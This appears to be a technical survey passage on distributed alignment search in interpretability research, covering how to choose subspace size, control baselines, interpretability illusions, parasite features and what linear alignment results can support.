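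The number of inputs matters here, not the number of pairs. A thousand inputs give almost a million pairs of different inputs but still only a thousand hidden states. Testing on held-out pairs made from the same inputs would miss overfitting to those inputs, so researchers should split the inputs before pairing them. *RAVEL* uses two such splits, one that holds out a quarter of the entities for testing and one that holds out a quarter of the prompt templates.

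### How researchers set k

DAS does not learn k, so Geiger and colleagues tried a few sizes by hand in their 2023 experiments. For the algorithm with both L and R, IIA in the first layer of the 16-neuron network was 0.88 with one dimension per variable, 0.97 with two, and 1.00 with eight, at which point the two variables fill the entire layer. These are training scores, but the score for one dimension is informative because a single direction is too small to hold two objects of four numbers each in any ordinary linear form.

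The same year, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the block along with the rotation. They pointed out that a layer with 1,024 dimensions would in principle require a separate run for every k from 1 to 1,024, and that trying only a few sizes might miss the right one. Their method places the rotated coordinates in a row and learns where the block for variable j begins and ends. Coordinate i gets the weight

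mᵢ = sigmoid((i − b_j)/β) · sigmoid((b_{j+1} − i)/β),

where b_j and b_{j+1} are the learned boundaries and the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. During training, each coordinate is a mixture of m parts source and 1 − m parts base. The researchers gradually lower β, which sharpens the boundaries, and for the final test they round every weight to 0 or 1.

They applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, on the task of classifying whether a price lay within a given range. Where the search succeeded, each yes-or-no variable occupied 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions by the end, and accuracy held steady while the blocks shrank. That is still roughly 200 to 400 dimensions, and about 0.8 to 1.5 million free parameters, for a variable with two values. The result shows that a block of this size is sufficient, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

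*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* still uses learned boundaries to avoid a manual search over k. However, when the search fails, the learned size is not informative about the variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition in two versions of a model. The learned blocks had 2,137 and 2,102 of 4,096 dimensions, but swapping them produced the predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems.

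Sutter and colleagues fix the block size k before each search. In their small network, they varied k for a non-linear map with one reversible layer, and IIA rose with both k and the map's hidden size. A researcher comparing two classes of map should therefore use the same k for both, or a difference in IIA may be due to the larger block.

Recent work tends to sweep k and report the result. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for where Gemma4-12B-it, whose hidden states have 3,840 dimensions, represents the answers to additions and subtractions. They counted a swap as successful only if the model then wrote the complete target number. In a preliminary sweep, k = 32 gave the best accuracy, but they chose k = 22, the smallest value tested that kept at least 90% of that accuracy in all four conditions (text or image, addition or subtraction). With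 22 dimensions, 69–86% of swaps succeeded.

The model writes numbers digit by digit, and nine of the 22 dimensions are enough to control the next digit. Changing the other 13 hardly affects that digit, but it redirected the following one in 77.6% of cases for pairs of numbers with the same first digit. A sweep scored only on the first digit could therefore have stopped at a smaller k and missed part of the number.

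Sweeps also help check whether a comparison between algorithms depends on the chosen dimension. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies how a model decides which of two lengths is greater. The favoured algorithm has one variable for the difference between the numbers and one for the difference between the units. It had a higher IIA than the alternatives at total block sizes of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. Because one alternative has four variables, the paper also compared the algorithms with 512 dimensions for each variable, and the favoured algorithm again had the highest IIA.

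The score in a sweep may also barely change with the number of dimensions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) looked for a subspace that distinguishes a model's correct statements from its incorrect ones, and tried seven sizes from 1 to 32. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the score was 0.943 with one dimension, 0.944 with two and 0.935 with 32. Although k = 2 scored highest, a gain of 0.001 does not justify a second dimension. These scores measure a classifier applied to the hidden states rather than the model's own output, so they are weaker evidence about what the model uses.

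### Untrained networks and control tasks

A high IIA is little evidence that a network has learned an algorithm if the same search does equally well on a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the four-object task. DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layers were small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16 input numbers. A wide random layer computes many different non-linear functions of the input, and a direction in that layer is a weighted sum of them. A linear map on such a layer can therefore approximate functions that a linear map on the input could not.

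Wu and colleagues made two comparisons of this kind. Replacing the learned rotation with a random one in Alpaca lowered IIA from 0.83 to 0.53 at the best-studied location. For two rival algorithms whose labels were less balanced, a random rotation still gave about 0.60, so a raw IIA of 0.70 is weaker evidence for them than for the favoured algorithm. They also searched for alignments in the first layer of an untrained LLaMA model of the same size, where IIA ranged from 0 to 0.69 depending on the token. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.66. The IIA of these alignments fell to 0 on every changed version of the task and on a second untrained model with different random weights.

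Large blocks do not always fit untrained models. The linear maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to the 410-million-parameter Pythia model had 262,144 free parameters, yet approached perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained. A high parameter count is therefore a reason to suspect that a map would fit even an untrained model, but confirming this requires fitting the map to an untrained copy.

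*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) added a control task. Its benchmark contains 29 tests of grammar, such as whether a model continues "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Every swap is one-dimensional, and the paper measures how far each swap shifts the log odds from the base's word to the source's. The control task replaces the two correct words with "dog" and "give" and retrains the direction. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control. The table compares DAS with a probe, whose direction comes from a linear classifier trained without the model's output.

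| Pythia model | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS had about three times the effect of the probe in every row, but in the two larger models it was less selective. Arora and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to DAS's access to the model's outputs during training. DAS also found effects in newly initialised models. So even choosing a single direction gives DAS enough freedom to push a model towards words unrelated to the task.

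The control changes the words but keeps the grouping of the sentences, so a direction that encodes singular and plural could still do well on it. It tests how strongly a direction can affect the output, not how many arbitrary labels it can memorise. To test memorisation, a researcher can assign each training input a random value of the variable and fit the map to the outputs those values imply.

Later work questions whether a larger effect is better evidence at all. On CausalGym, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of copying the whole state, even though the whole state includes the direction that DAS found. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this is possible. Let w be the gradient of the log odds with respect to the hidden state. To first order, swapping a block with directions U changes the log odds by

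(Uᵀw) · (Uᵀ(h_s − h_b)),

and the effects of perpendicular blocks add up to the effect of the whole state. A block can exceed the whole only if the remaining dimensions push the output back.

When all pairs share the same two answers, w points in almost the same direction for every pair at the last state before the output. If θ is the angle between w and the average change in the state, the largest effect that a single direction can have is

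½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. This is 1.5 times at 60 degrees and 3.4 times at 80 degrees. No block with more dimensions can exceed this maximum, to first order. On tasks with two fixed answers, a larger k therefore offers almost nothing, and a growing effect is not a reason to enlarge the block. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead of maximising the probability of the source's word.

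### A procedure for choosing k

1. Draw pairs in which base and source often differ in variables other than the one being swapped. Work out or measure the IIA at k = 0 and k = d. If either is already high, change the pairs.
2. Divide the inputs into training and test sets before pairing them, and note how many distinct training inputs there are compared with d.
3. Start at k = 1 and double it, with several random starts at each size. Stopping at 1 would be premature, because a circular code needs two dimensions. Plot the held-out IIA against k.
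4. Run the same search at the same sizes on an untrained copy of the network and on a control task with arbitrary labels. Add a random block of each size as a baseline.
5. Report the smallest k beyond which held-out IIA improves by no more than the variation between runs, together with the whole curve. A fixed rule such as the 90% used by Juan and colleagues also works if the researcher sets it in advance.

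When interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is plotted against the subspace dimension k, the gap between the trained network's curve and the baselines matters more than the height of the curve. If the trained network's IIA is high at k = 2 and the untrained copy's stays at chance, those two dimensions carry information that training produced. If both curves rise together as k grows, the extra dimensions are raising IIA by giving the alignment map more freedom to fit the test.

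When a variable with two values needs dozens of dimensions, the block may contain the inputs used to compute the variable instead of the variable itself. It is then worth searching inside the block, with the same search that found the two words in BERT, before running any other check on the subspace. If the search finds these inputs, the researcher should propose an algorithm in which this layer still holds them separately, and look for the computed variable in a later layer.

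## Testing whether a linear map has found a variable the network uses

Even if a one-dimensional block scores well on held-out inputs, the network may not use it. A swap measures a difference between two inputs and moves the hidden state according to that difference. If one direction distinguishes the inputs and an unrelated direction affects the output, a linear map can connect the two even though the original network does not. The edited network then behaves as if the block held the variable. This can happen with both rotations and oblique maps.

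### Directions that work when the whole layer does not

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that returns its input. It maps a number x to three neurons with values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could change the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third neuron carries x to the output.

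Let the base be 1 and the source 3, so that the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). A swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two neurons, gives (2, 1, 1). The output is 2 + 1 = 3, the same as if we had swapped in the third neuron from the source. But swapping the first two neurons completely gives (3, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. The swap along the single direction produces the source's output only because it moves the second neuron by half the difference in the first.

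The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model must name the person mentioned only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The layer-8 MLP contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction among that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in logits. At 100% the preference is gone, and a negative number means it grew.

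| What the swap copies | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part they do not read | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity, the matrix's null space, have no effect on anything later. In the residual stream, at least one later component reads each direction, so the researchers used the 192 dimensions that feed the queries of three of the reading heads as a stand-in for the part that matters.

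The MLP result held on test sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting does not explain it. Blocks of 100 dimensions gave a slightly stronger illusion than single directions. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with a larger effect than the original one, so such a swap can succeed even if the MLP has learned nothing.

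In GPT-2 XL, intervening along similar directions made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again the effect disappeared when the researchers copied the whole MLP state or left out the unread part. They also showed that editing a fact with ROME, which changes an MLP's output matrix, is often nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction. This may explain why ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

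### Whether using a null space is a fault

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues object that a faithful representation need not be perpendicular to the null space of whatever reads it, according to Sutter and colleagues' summary in *Parasite Features*.

A direction can lie partly in the next layer's null space and still capture a variable the network uses. Suppose a network stores x as (x, x) and the next layer reads only the second neuron. The direction (1, 1)/√2 has half its squared length in the null space, yet a swap along it copies exactly what the network stored. Leaving out the unread part makes no difference here, because the second neuron also differs between the inputs. In GPT-2's MLP, leaving it out reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction is suspect when activations barely vary between ordinary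 inputs along the part that later components read.

We cannot tell from the algebra of a single layer which direction is the real one, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge for their tiny network. Along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the state has a component of x/√2 and the output has a weight of √2, so this direction accounts for an output of x just as the third neuron does. A suitable rotation of the axes makes it the faithful direction and makes the other two axes the disconnected and dormant pair.

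They instead argue against the MLP direction based on the architecture. A similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components holds two copies of the same signal that happen to cancel.

Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can succeed, and generalise, where copying the entire component does nothing. The reply showed that reliance on a null space does not prove that a representation is unfaithful. The two positions are compatible. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also joined the original paper as a co-author for its 2024 conference version.

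### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues describe a broader problem, the parasite feature, which does not depend on a null space. A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, with a steering direction, which changes the output. Both directions may be active and useful, but the network processes them independently, so it does not use the first to set the second.

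The motivating example adds a neuron to an English language model. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is male or female, but the rest of the model doesn't use it, so the model's behavior doesn't change. A map that combines this neuron with the direction for grammatical number can make the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural.

The theorem gives conditions under which some invertible linear map does this perfectly. Let p be a hidden state's coordinate along the discriminative direction and q its coordinate along the steering direction, both centred on zero.

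1. Steering: there is a threshold t such that the network gives one output whenever q is above t and the other whenever q is below −t.
2. Discrimination: p is above some positive number c for every input with the property, and below −c for every input without it.
3. Separation: the two directions are not parallel, and gap/spread > (max + t)/(2c). Here "gap" is the smallest distance between any input's |q| and the threshold t, "max" is the largest |q|, and "spread" is the largest difference in p between two inputs of the same kind.

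If the directions are perpendicular, the swap changes the steering coordinate to

q′ = q_b + λ(p_s − p_b),

where b and s mark the base and the source. The multiplier λ must lie between (max + t)/(2c) and gap/spread. It is then large enough to carry a state across the threshold when the inputs differ in the property, but too small to do so when they do not.

For example, let |p| lie between 2.1 and 2.3, so c can be 2 and the spread is 0.2. Let |q| lie between 1.5 and 3, with a threshold of 1. The gap is then 0.5, and λ can be anything between 1 and 2.5. With λ = 2, inputs that differ in the property move q by at least 8.4, which is enough to cross the threshold from any starting point. Inputs that share the property move q by at most 0.4, which is never enough to cross it.

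The proof shows that a swap between inputs of the same kind does not change the network's output, so the output after the swap matches the algorithm's only if the original output did. The steering condition is demanding because q must determine the output whatever the rest of the state is. The theorem does not establish how often real networks satisfy this condition.

A second theorem, in the appendix, covers rotations. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify a small difference. Swapping along the direction halfway between the two gives

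q′ = ½(q_b + q_s) + ½(p_s − p_b).

The proof therefore requires c to exceed max + t, so the property must separate the inputs by more than the steering direction ever varies. Among inputs of the same kind, the spread in p plus the spread in q must also be less than twice the gap. The example above fails the first requirement, because c is 2 and max + t is 4. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them does not make a rotation safe.

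### Making gender control the verb

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more general than rotations to find parasites in real models. The map rotates the whole state, applies an invertible linear transformation to the first two coordinates, and swaps the first one. The reading and writing directions can then differ, but only within one plane.

In Pythia-1B, they trained such maps to produce a singular verb after "The man next to the counter" and a plural one after "The woman next to the counter", a rule that neither English nor the model follows. They trained on 400 pairs, intervened at the last token of the subject and tested on 50 new pairs. When both subjects had the same gender, the swap was supposed to change nothing. The maps with the extra step had strong effects in many layers, strongest in layer 4. Rotations also had some effect, but less consistently.

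The table gives results for two other models at selected layers. Each number is the change in the log odds of the intended verb form, so a value of 2.5 means the odds rose about twelvefold.

| Layer | GPT-2 medium, rotation | GPT-2 medium, with linear step | Qwen2-1.5B, rotation | Qwen2-1.5B, with linear step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 | 2.46 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.05 |
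| 8 | 1.65 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.56 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 2.83 |
| 14 | 2.31 | 1.08 | 1.80 | 2.55 |
| 17 | 1.44 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 2.19 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 1.66 | 2.06 |
| 23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 1.70 |

The linear step helped in nearly every layer of Qwen2-1.5B but did not help in GPT-2 medium, where rotations alone raised the odds of the wrong verb form more than twelvefold. The GPT-2 medium result is a concern for anyone who relies on the orthogonality of standard DAS for protection, though Sutter and colleagues do not settle whether the rotations found parasites there.

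### The carry in two-digit addition

That parasite would mislead no one, because nobody would propose that gender sets verb number. The second experiment concerns a variable that researchers did propose, the carry in addition. To add 27 and 64, an algorithm can add the ones digits and, because 7 + 4 exceeds 9, carry one to the tens. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of such sums correctly. The MIB benchmark included the carry as a plausible variable in this model, but rotations failed to align it.

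Replacing the carry with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps at the last token on 34,400 pairs and tested them on 1,000 others. With the two-dimensional linear step, the carry variable aligned well, most closely at layer 20. A researcher could easily conclude that the network already represented the carry and that rotations were too restrictive to find it.

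To test that conclusion, the researchers kept the carry as the property to read but trained the map to raise or lower the answer by n instead of 10. The swap worked at least 96.6% of the time for every n from 1 to 9. No sensible algorithm adds 3 because the ones digits sum to more than 9, so the map must have supplied the connection between the carry and the change in the answer. Success with n = 10 is therefore not evidence that the network makes this connection, although the network could still use a carry that it encodes in some other way.

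This control is easy to run and works for any variable whose effect can be replaced with an arbitrary one. It measures what the class of maps can do at that site. It cannot show that a particular alignment is false, because the network may use a real carry at a site where parasites are also possible.

### Removing the subspace

If the network needs a block, deleting it should lower accuracy. Sutter and colleagues set the state's component in the fitted plane to zero at layer 20 and let Llama finish the sum. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% when they zeroed the component in each of ten random planes instead. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 require a carry, so a model that had lost the carry altogether would fail far more often.

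The plane is therefore sufficient to control the answer but hardly necessary for producing it. The small drop is still more than twice the variation among the random planes (0.13 points), so the plane may play a minor role. The drop may also understate that role, because later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, and the network may keep a second copy of the variable elsewhere.

A large drop would be ambiguous too. It would show that the subspace contained something the network needed, but that could be a different variable. Deleting the component can also leave a state that later layers handle badly. The check cannot be used when the network does not perform the task, as with gender and verb number.

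### Plotting the output across the plane

A two-dimensional block allows a more direct look at the connection. Sutter and colleagues moved test prompts to points all over the fitted plane and recorded how the output changed. They then marked where the prompts lie without intervention.

Pythia-1B uses a variable for whether a subject is singular or plural. Singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form, and moving a singular prompt to where the plural prompts lie made the verb plural. In both parasitic cases, the two kinds of prompt were clearly separated, but all of them lay in a region where the output did not change. The output changed only along the other diagonal, away from where either kind of prompt naturally lies.

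The prompts' positions are more informative than the right angle between the diagonals, because the fitted linear step can change the angles in the plot by stretching one axis but cannot move the prompts out of the region that determines their output. Swapping both coordinates of the plane instead of one provides the same test without a plot, since it puts the base where the source naturally lies. If swapping one coordinate changes the output and swapping both does not, the effect depends on separating two things that vary together in ordinary inputs.

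Cancellation of this kind suggests that the map has not found a variable the network uses, but it doesn't prove it. In the tiny network, the third neuron does carry x, yet swapping it together with the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 also leaves the output unchanged. The comparison is more convincing when the larger block is a natural unit chosen in advance, such as the complete output of an MLP.

### Comparing with the whole state

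Tanyel and Ayvaz made that comparison in six models with up to a billion parameters, at 18,221 sites, each a layer and a region of the sentence. At 16,489 of them, the direction learned by one-dimensional DAS changed the log odds significantly more than copying the whole state did. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B read a film review whose verb was either positive or negative. Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of switching the entire input, while the learned direction produced 86%.

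Much of the excess came from changes in later attention weights. When the researchers repeated the swaps with all of these weights held at their values for the base input, the total excess fell by 58%, but the whole-state copies kept 90% of their effect. A learned direction can make the last position attend more to the edited position, even if the natural difference between the inputs would not.

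Copying a state may also appear to have no effect because the relevant information is in two places, so Tanyel and Ayvaz tried copying each site together with one other region of the same layer. At 4,300 sites, copying the whole state still had no significant positive effect, although DAS did. Most of those DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the input.

This check suits variables for which the algorithm predicts the source's own answer. It doesn't work for the carry, because copying the whole final state from 18 + 11 would push the answer towards 29, not the 81 the algorithm predicts. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that a learned effect is faithful, because a parasitic effect smaller than the whole-state effect would also pass.

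### Measuring distance from natural states

Swaps can also mislead by creating states that the network never produces. Grant and colleagues proved that this is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. Swaps always produce states inside the original set only if that set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates has this property.

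They also measured the effect in practice for swaps with Boundless DAS and for two other kinds of intervention. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that the points in one cloud have to move to match another cloud. In each case, the edited states were further from the natural states than natural states were from each other.

Whether this divergence matters depends on the claim. If the unfamiliar part of the state lies in the null space of the next matrix, it doesn't change the product. A swap that changes only the size of a coordinate also has no effect if later layers use only the coordinate's sign. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless for claims about the computation as a whole.

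Their harmful case is a circuit with two kinds of input, A and B. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Three neurons take the state as input, and the circuit outputs "A" if any of them is active. A researcher adds the average difference between A and B to the first B state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The circuit now outputs "A", as intended, but only because of the third neuron, which no natural state activates. The intervention works through a hidden pathway, so its success is weak evidence of how the circuit normally recognises A. In an extended version of the circuit, the same edit appears safe in one context but produces a third output, "C", in another.

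To reduce the divergence, the researchers added a penalty to the DAS loss. For each swap, they averaged natural states that have the values the swap should produce. Call this average h*. The penalty is

½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h*),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. On the price task from the original Boundless DAS experiments, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

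A version that applies the penalty to each block separately also worked without the usual loss. On artificial data with ten classes, it reduced the distance along the two meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering IIA. Maps fitted on one group of classes transferred better to another group. Across these runs, larger distances in training correlated with lower IIA on the new classes and accounted for 73% of the variation in that IIA.

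The penalty depends on natural states with the right combination of values, which may not exist. No ordinary input has the ones digits 7 and 4 without a carry, so a swap that changes only the carry must create an unfamiliar state even if the network uses that variable. Averages of natural states can also be unnatural. In the circuit above, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the three neurons, so the circuit does not classify it as A.

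An edited state can be close to natural states even when the map has found a direction that steers the output but that the network doesn't use for the variable. Sutter and colleagues point out that such a direction may be active on other inputs, so the edited state can resemble states the network often produces, though not for this input. For instance, giving the state for "woman" a plural value might produce a state close to the one for "women". Researchers should therefore compare edited states with natural states that share the intended values, not just with natural states in general.

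### Checking other variables and new inputs

RAVEL requires that swapping one of an entity's attributes leave the others unchanged, which exposes subspaces that hold several variables at once. But a subspace the network doesn't normally use can still pass if it contains a direction that steers verb number without changing anything else the benchmark tests.

It also helps to test the variable's other consequences. If a block holds a city's country, replacing it should change the network's answers about currency and language as well as the country's name. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that editing a single fact often leaves related facts unchanged. This test is of little use for a variable like the carry, which affects only the tens digit.

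Testing on new inputs exposes maps that have memorised their training examples, but parasites can generalise. In another experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter and colleagues trained a map to let the topic of a sentence, entertainment or food, control whether the model called its sentiment positive or negative. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from the training sentences. Swapping the topic still raised the odds of the intended label over the other 37-fold. The map generalised because it only required the new nouns to fall on the correct side of the discriminative direction.

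When IIA is well above chance but far from perfect, it also helps to look at which pairs fail. *Bucketing the Good Apples* does this with a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃". DAS found a block for the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. Grouping the inputs by which swaps succeeded showed that the block worked mainly where "o₁ and o₂" was false. In those cases the answer is o₃, so a block that tracks only o₃ looks like a block for the answer. Adding "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm as a separate variable then led to a nearly perfect alignment for that variable. This method helps diagnose partial matches, but not a parasite that succeeds on every pair, because then there are no failures to examine.

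### How much protection linearity still gives

The two theorems show that linearity is not a sufficient safeguard, and the experiments show that the problem occurs in trained language models. Linear maps are still less permissive than unrestricted ones. Unlike a lookup table, a linear parasite needs a direction that already separates the inputs and another that already steers the output, with enough separation between them.

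It is less clear how often this misleads researchers. Sutter and colleagues designed most of their examples to be absurd, and the carry is the only one anyone had seriously proposed. Together, the removal test, the plot and the arbitrary values of n are strong evidence that this alignment is parasitic, but that evidence comes from one layer of one model.

Orthogonal maps need the same checks, although requiring orthogonality gives some further protection. It prevented the false match for the carry, and it makes the theorem's conditions harder to meet. But Makelov and colleagues found their illusion with a single orthogonal direction, and rotations gave gender a large influence over verbs in GPT-2 medium.

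None of this favours non-linear maps, because any class of maps that includes the linear ones can fit the same spurious alignments, as well as others that no linear map can express.

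## Stating what a linear result shows

How much a researcher can claim from a linear search, even after checking it for spurious matches, depends on why they allowed only linear maps. If the restriction is a convention, it defines the target of the search as a linear subspace of a given size whose contents behave like the variable. The restriction can instead be an empirical commitment, the belief that if the network uses the variable at that site, it encodes the variable in such a subspace.

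Lee and colleagues give a clear example of the convention, a 2019 study in which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning used a linear probe to recover distances in syntax trees from hidden states. They kept the probe linear so that it would not learn to parse sentences itself, and did not claim that networks must encode syntax linearly. Researchers working on alignment maps more often commit to linear encoding. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks, and remark that all of them assume linear maps can identify the relevant causal structure if it is present.

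### What successes and failures support

*Arithmetic in the Wild* has one result of each kind, from experiments that swap the starting month in questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The table lists sentences a report could use.

| Result | Linearity as a convention | Linearity as an empirical commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The swap works before the layer-18 MLP | "Swapping an 8-dimensional subspace changed the starting month as predicted in more than 95% of cases." | "The model encodes the starting month linearly here and computes the answer from it." |
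| The swap mostly fails after that MLP | "The same kind of swap succeeded about 80 percentage points less often." | "The model no longer uses the starting month here." |

The sentences in the middle column are true however the network encodes months, but those on the right need further support. The claim about encoding and use needs the checks for parasite features. The claim that the model no longer uses the month needs a reason to think that the MLP did not leave the month encoded non-linearly. "No longer uses" is safer than "no longer contains", because an MLP only adds to the residual stream, so the earlier contribution may still be there.

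A short calculation shows that the commitment matters far more for failures than for successes. Let q be the probability that the network encodes the variable linearly, given that it uses it at this site. Let s be the probability that the search finds a linear encoding that exists, and f the probability that the search succeeds although the network does not use the variable. If a linear search always fails on a non-linear encoding, then

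odds after a success = odds before × qs/f,

odds after a failure = odds before × (1 − qs)/(1 − f).

Take even odds at the start, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

| Confidence in linearity (q) | Probability that the network uses the variable, after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% |

A successful linear alignment should persuade someone who doubts linearity almost as much as someone who believes in it. The false-positive rate, f, matters more for successes. If f rises to 0.4, the 90% in the table falls to 68%, so controls strengthen a positive result more than arguments about encoding do. After a failure, someone who believes in linearity can nearly rule out the variable, but someone who doubts it learns much less. The failure of rotations to align the carry in Llama's addition is therefore weak evidence that the model has no carry. Sutter and colleagues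 stress that the model could represent such a feature non-linearly even when the alignment found with a wider class of maps is parasitic.

Many reports contain negative results that are easy to miss. The claim that a network computes the equalities in layer 1 and has merged them by layer 3 relies on a successful search for the equalities in layer 1 and a failed one in layer 3. The claim that a network uses one algorithm rather than another relies partly on a failed search for the second algorithm's variables. Both claims need the commitment that the network encodes such variables linearly. Without it, the researcher can say only that linear control of the equalities weakens between the layers, or that linear maps fit one algorithm better.

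The word "represents" is stronger still. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and it can misrepresent the property. Swaps mainly test whether the system uses the information. To test for misrepresentation, a researcher can look at the model's mistakes. Suppose the model answers "January" when asked for the month six months after August. If the block for the starting month holds July, the model has misrepresented the month and then added correctly. If it holds August, the error arose elsewhere.

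### The charge of arbitrariness

The case against the restriction begins with the definition of causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define a constructive abstraction through an alignment that assigns low-level variables to high-level ones. The match must be an exact transformation, which means that

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω finds the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to i. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. The equation constrains what τ preserves but not its functional form, so a researcher who rejects an algorithm because only a non-linear map fits it has added a requirement to the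 theory.

The triviality theorem shows that researchers need some restriction on alignment maps, but not that the restriction must be linearity. The maps that Sutter and colleagues used to find parasites belong to a series of classes that differ little from one to the next. Each map rotates the state and then applies an invertible linear transformation to the first i coordinates. With i = 1, the second step only rescales a coordinate, which doesn't affect a swap of that coordinate. With i = d, the class contains every invertible linear map. Beyond that are reversible networks with one narrow layer, then wider and deeper ones. The theorem excludes only the unrestricted end of this sequence and gives no reason to stop at rotations, at i = 2 or at i = d.

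Researchers who study probes faced the same choice and did not settle it. Sutter and colleagues list several of their proposals, including reporting the whole trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and training probes to give the shortest description of the data. These methods show the trade-off, but the researcher still has to choose a point on it.

Neuroscientists disagree about linear maps for similar reasons. Geiger and colleagues cite some work arguing that arbitrary linear maps between brain recordings and models are too permissive and other work arguing that they may be too restrictive.

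The most serious part of the charge is circularity. Sutter and colleagues ask what causal abstraction can teach us about how networks encode information if its methods already assume an answer. Suppose a network uses 100 variables, and a linear search finds 90% of the linear ones. The search finds about 86 variables if 95 are linear and 45 if only 50 are. In both cases, every variable it finds is linear. Researchers who take each failure to mean that the network does not use the variable will therefore produce a literature with no exceptions to linearity, whether the true number is 95 or 50.

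The survey by Lee and colleagues suggests that this is a real risk. It classifies papers by how they use the linear representation hypothesis, and finds that 38 rely on it to justify a linear method. Eleven offer supporting examples, six offer counterexamples and two test it statistically, with some papers in more than one group. The classification is coarse, since the 38 include *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, which criticises the assumption. But a few doubtful entries would not remove so large an imbalance.

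Lee and colleagues also object that researchers justify linear methods by citing results from different settings. A result about one feature in the last layer may support a linear method for that feature in that layer, but researchers cite it when they study other features in middle layers. This creates an illusion of theoretical support. If linearity is false in a particular setting, a theorem that assumes it doesn't apply there. The observations from an experiment that used a linear method still stand, but there is less reason to have used that method, and a non-linear one might have found more.

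### Two replies

Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case whether to restrict alignment maps to linear ones. Researchers with reason to believe that the features of interest are linear may restrict the maps accordingly, while others may have to study the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues add that researchers should not hesitate to try more expressive maps when simple ones fail, provided they check whether the resulting pathways are parasitic.

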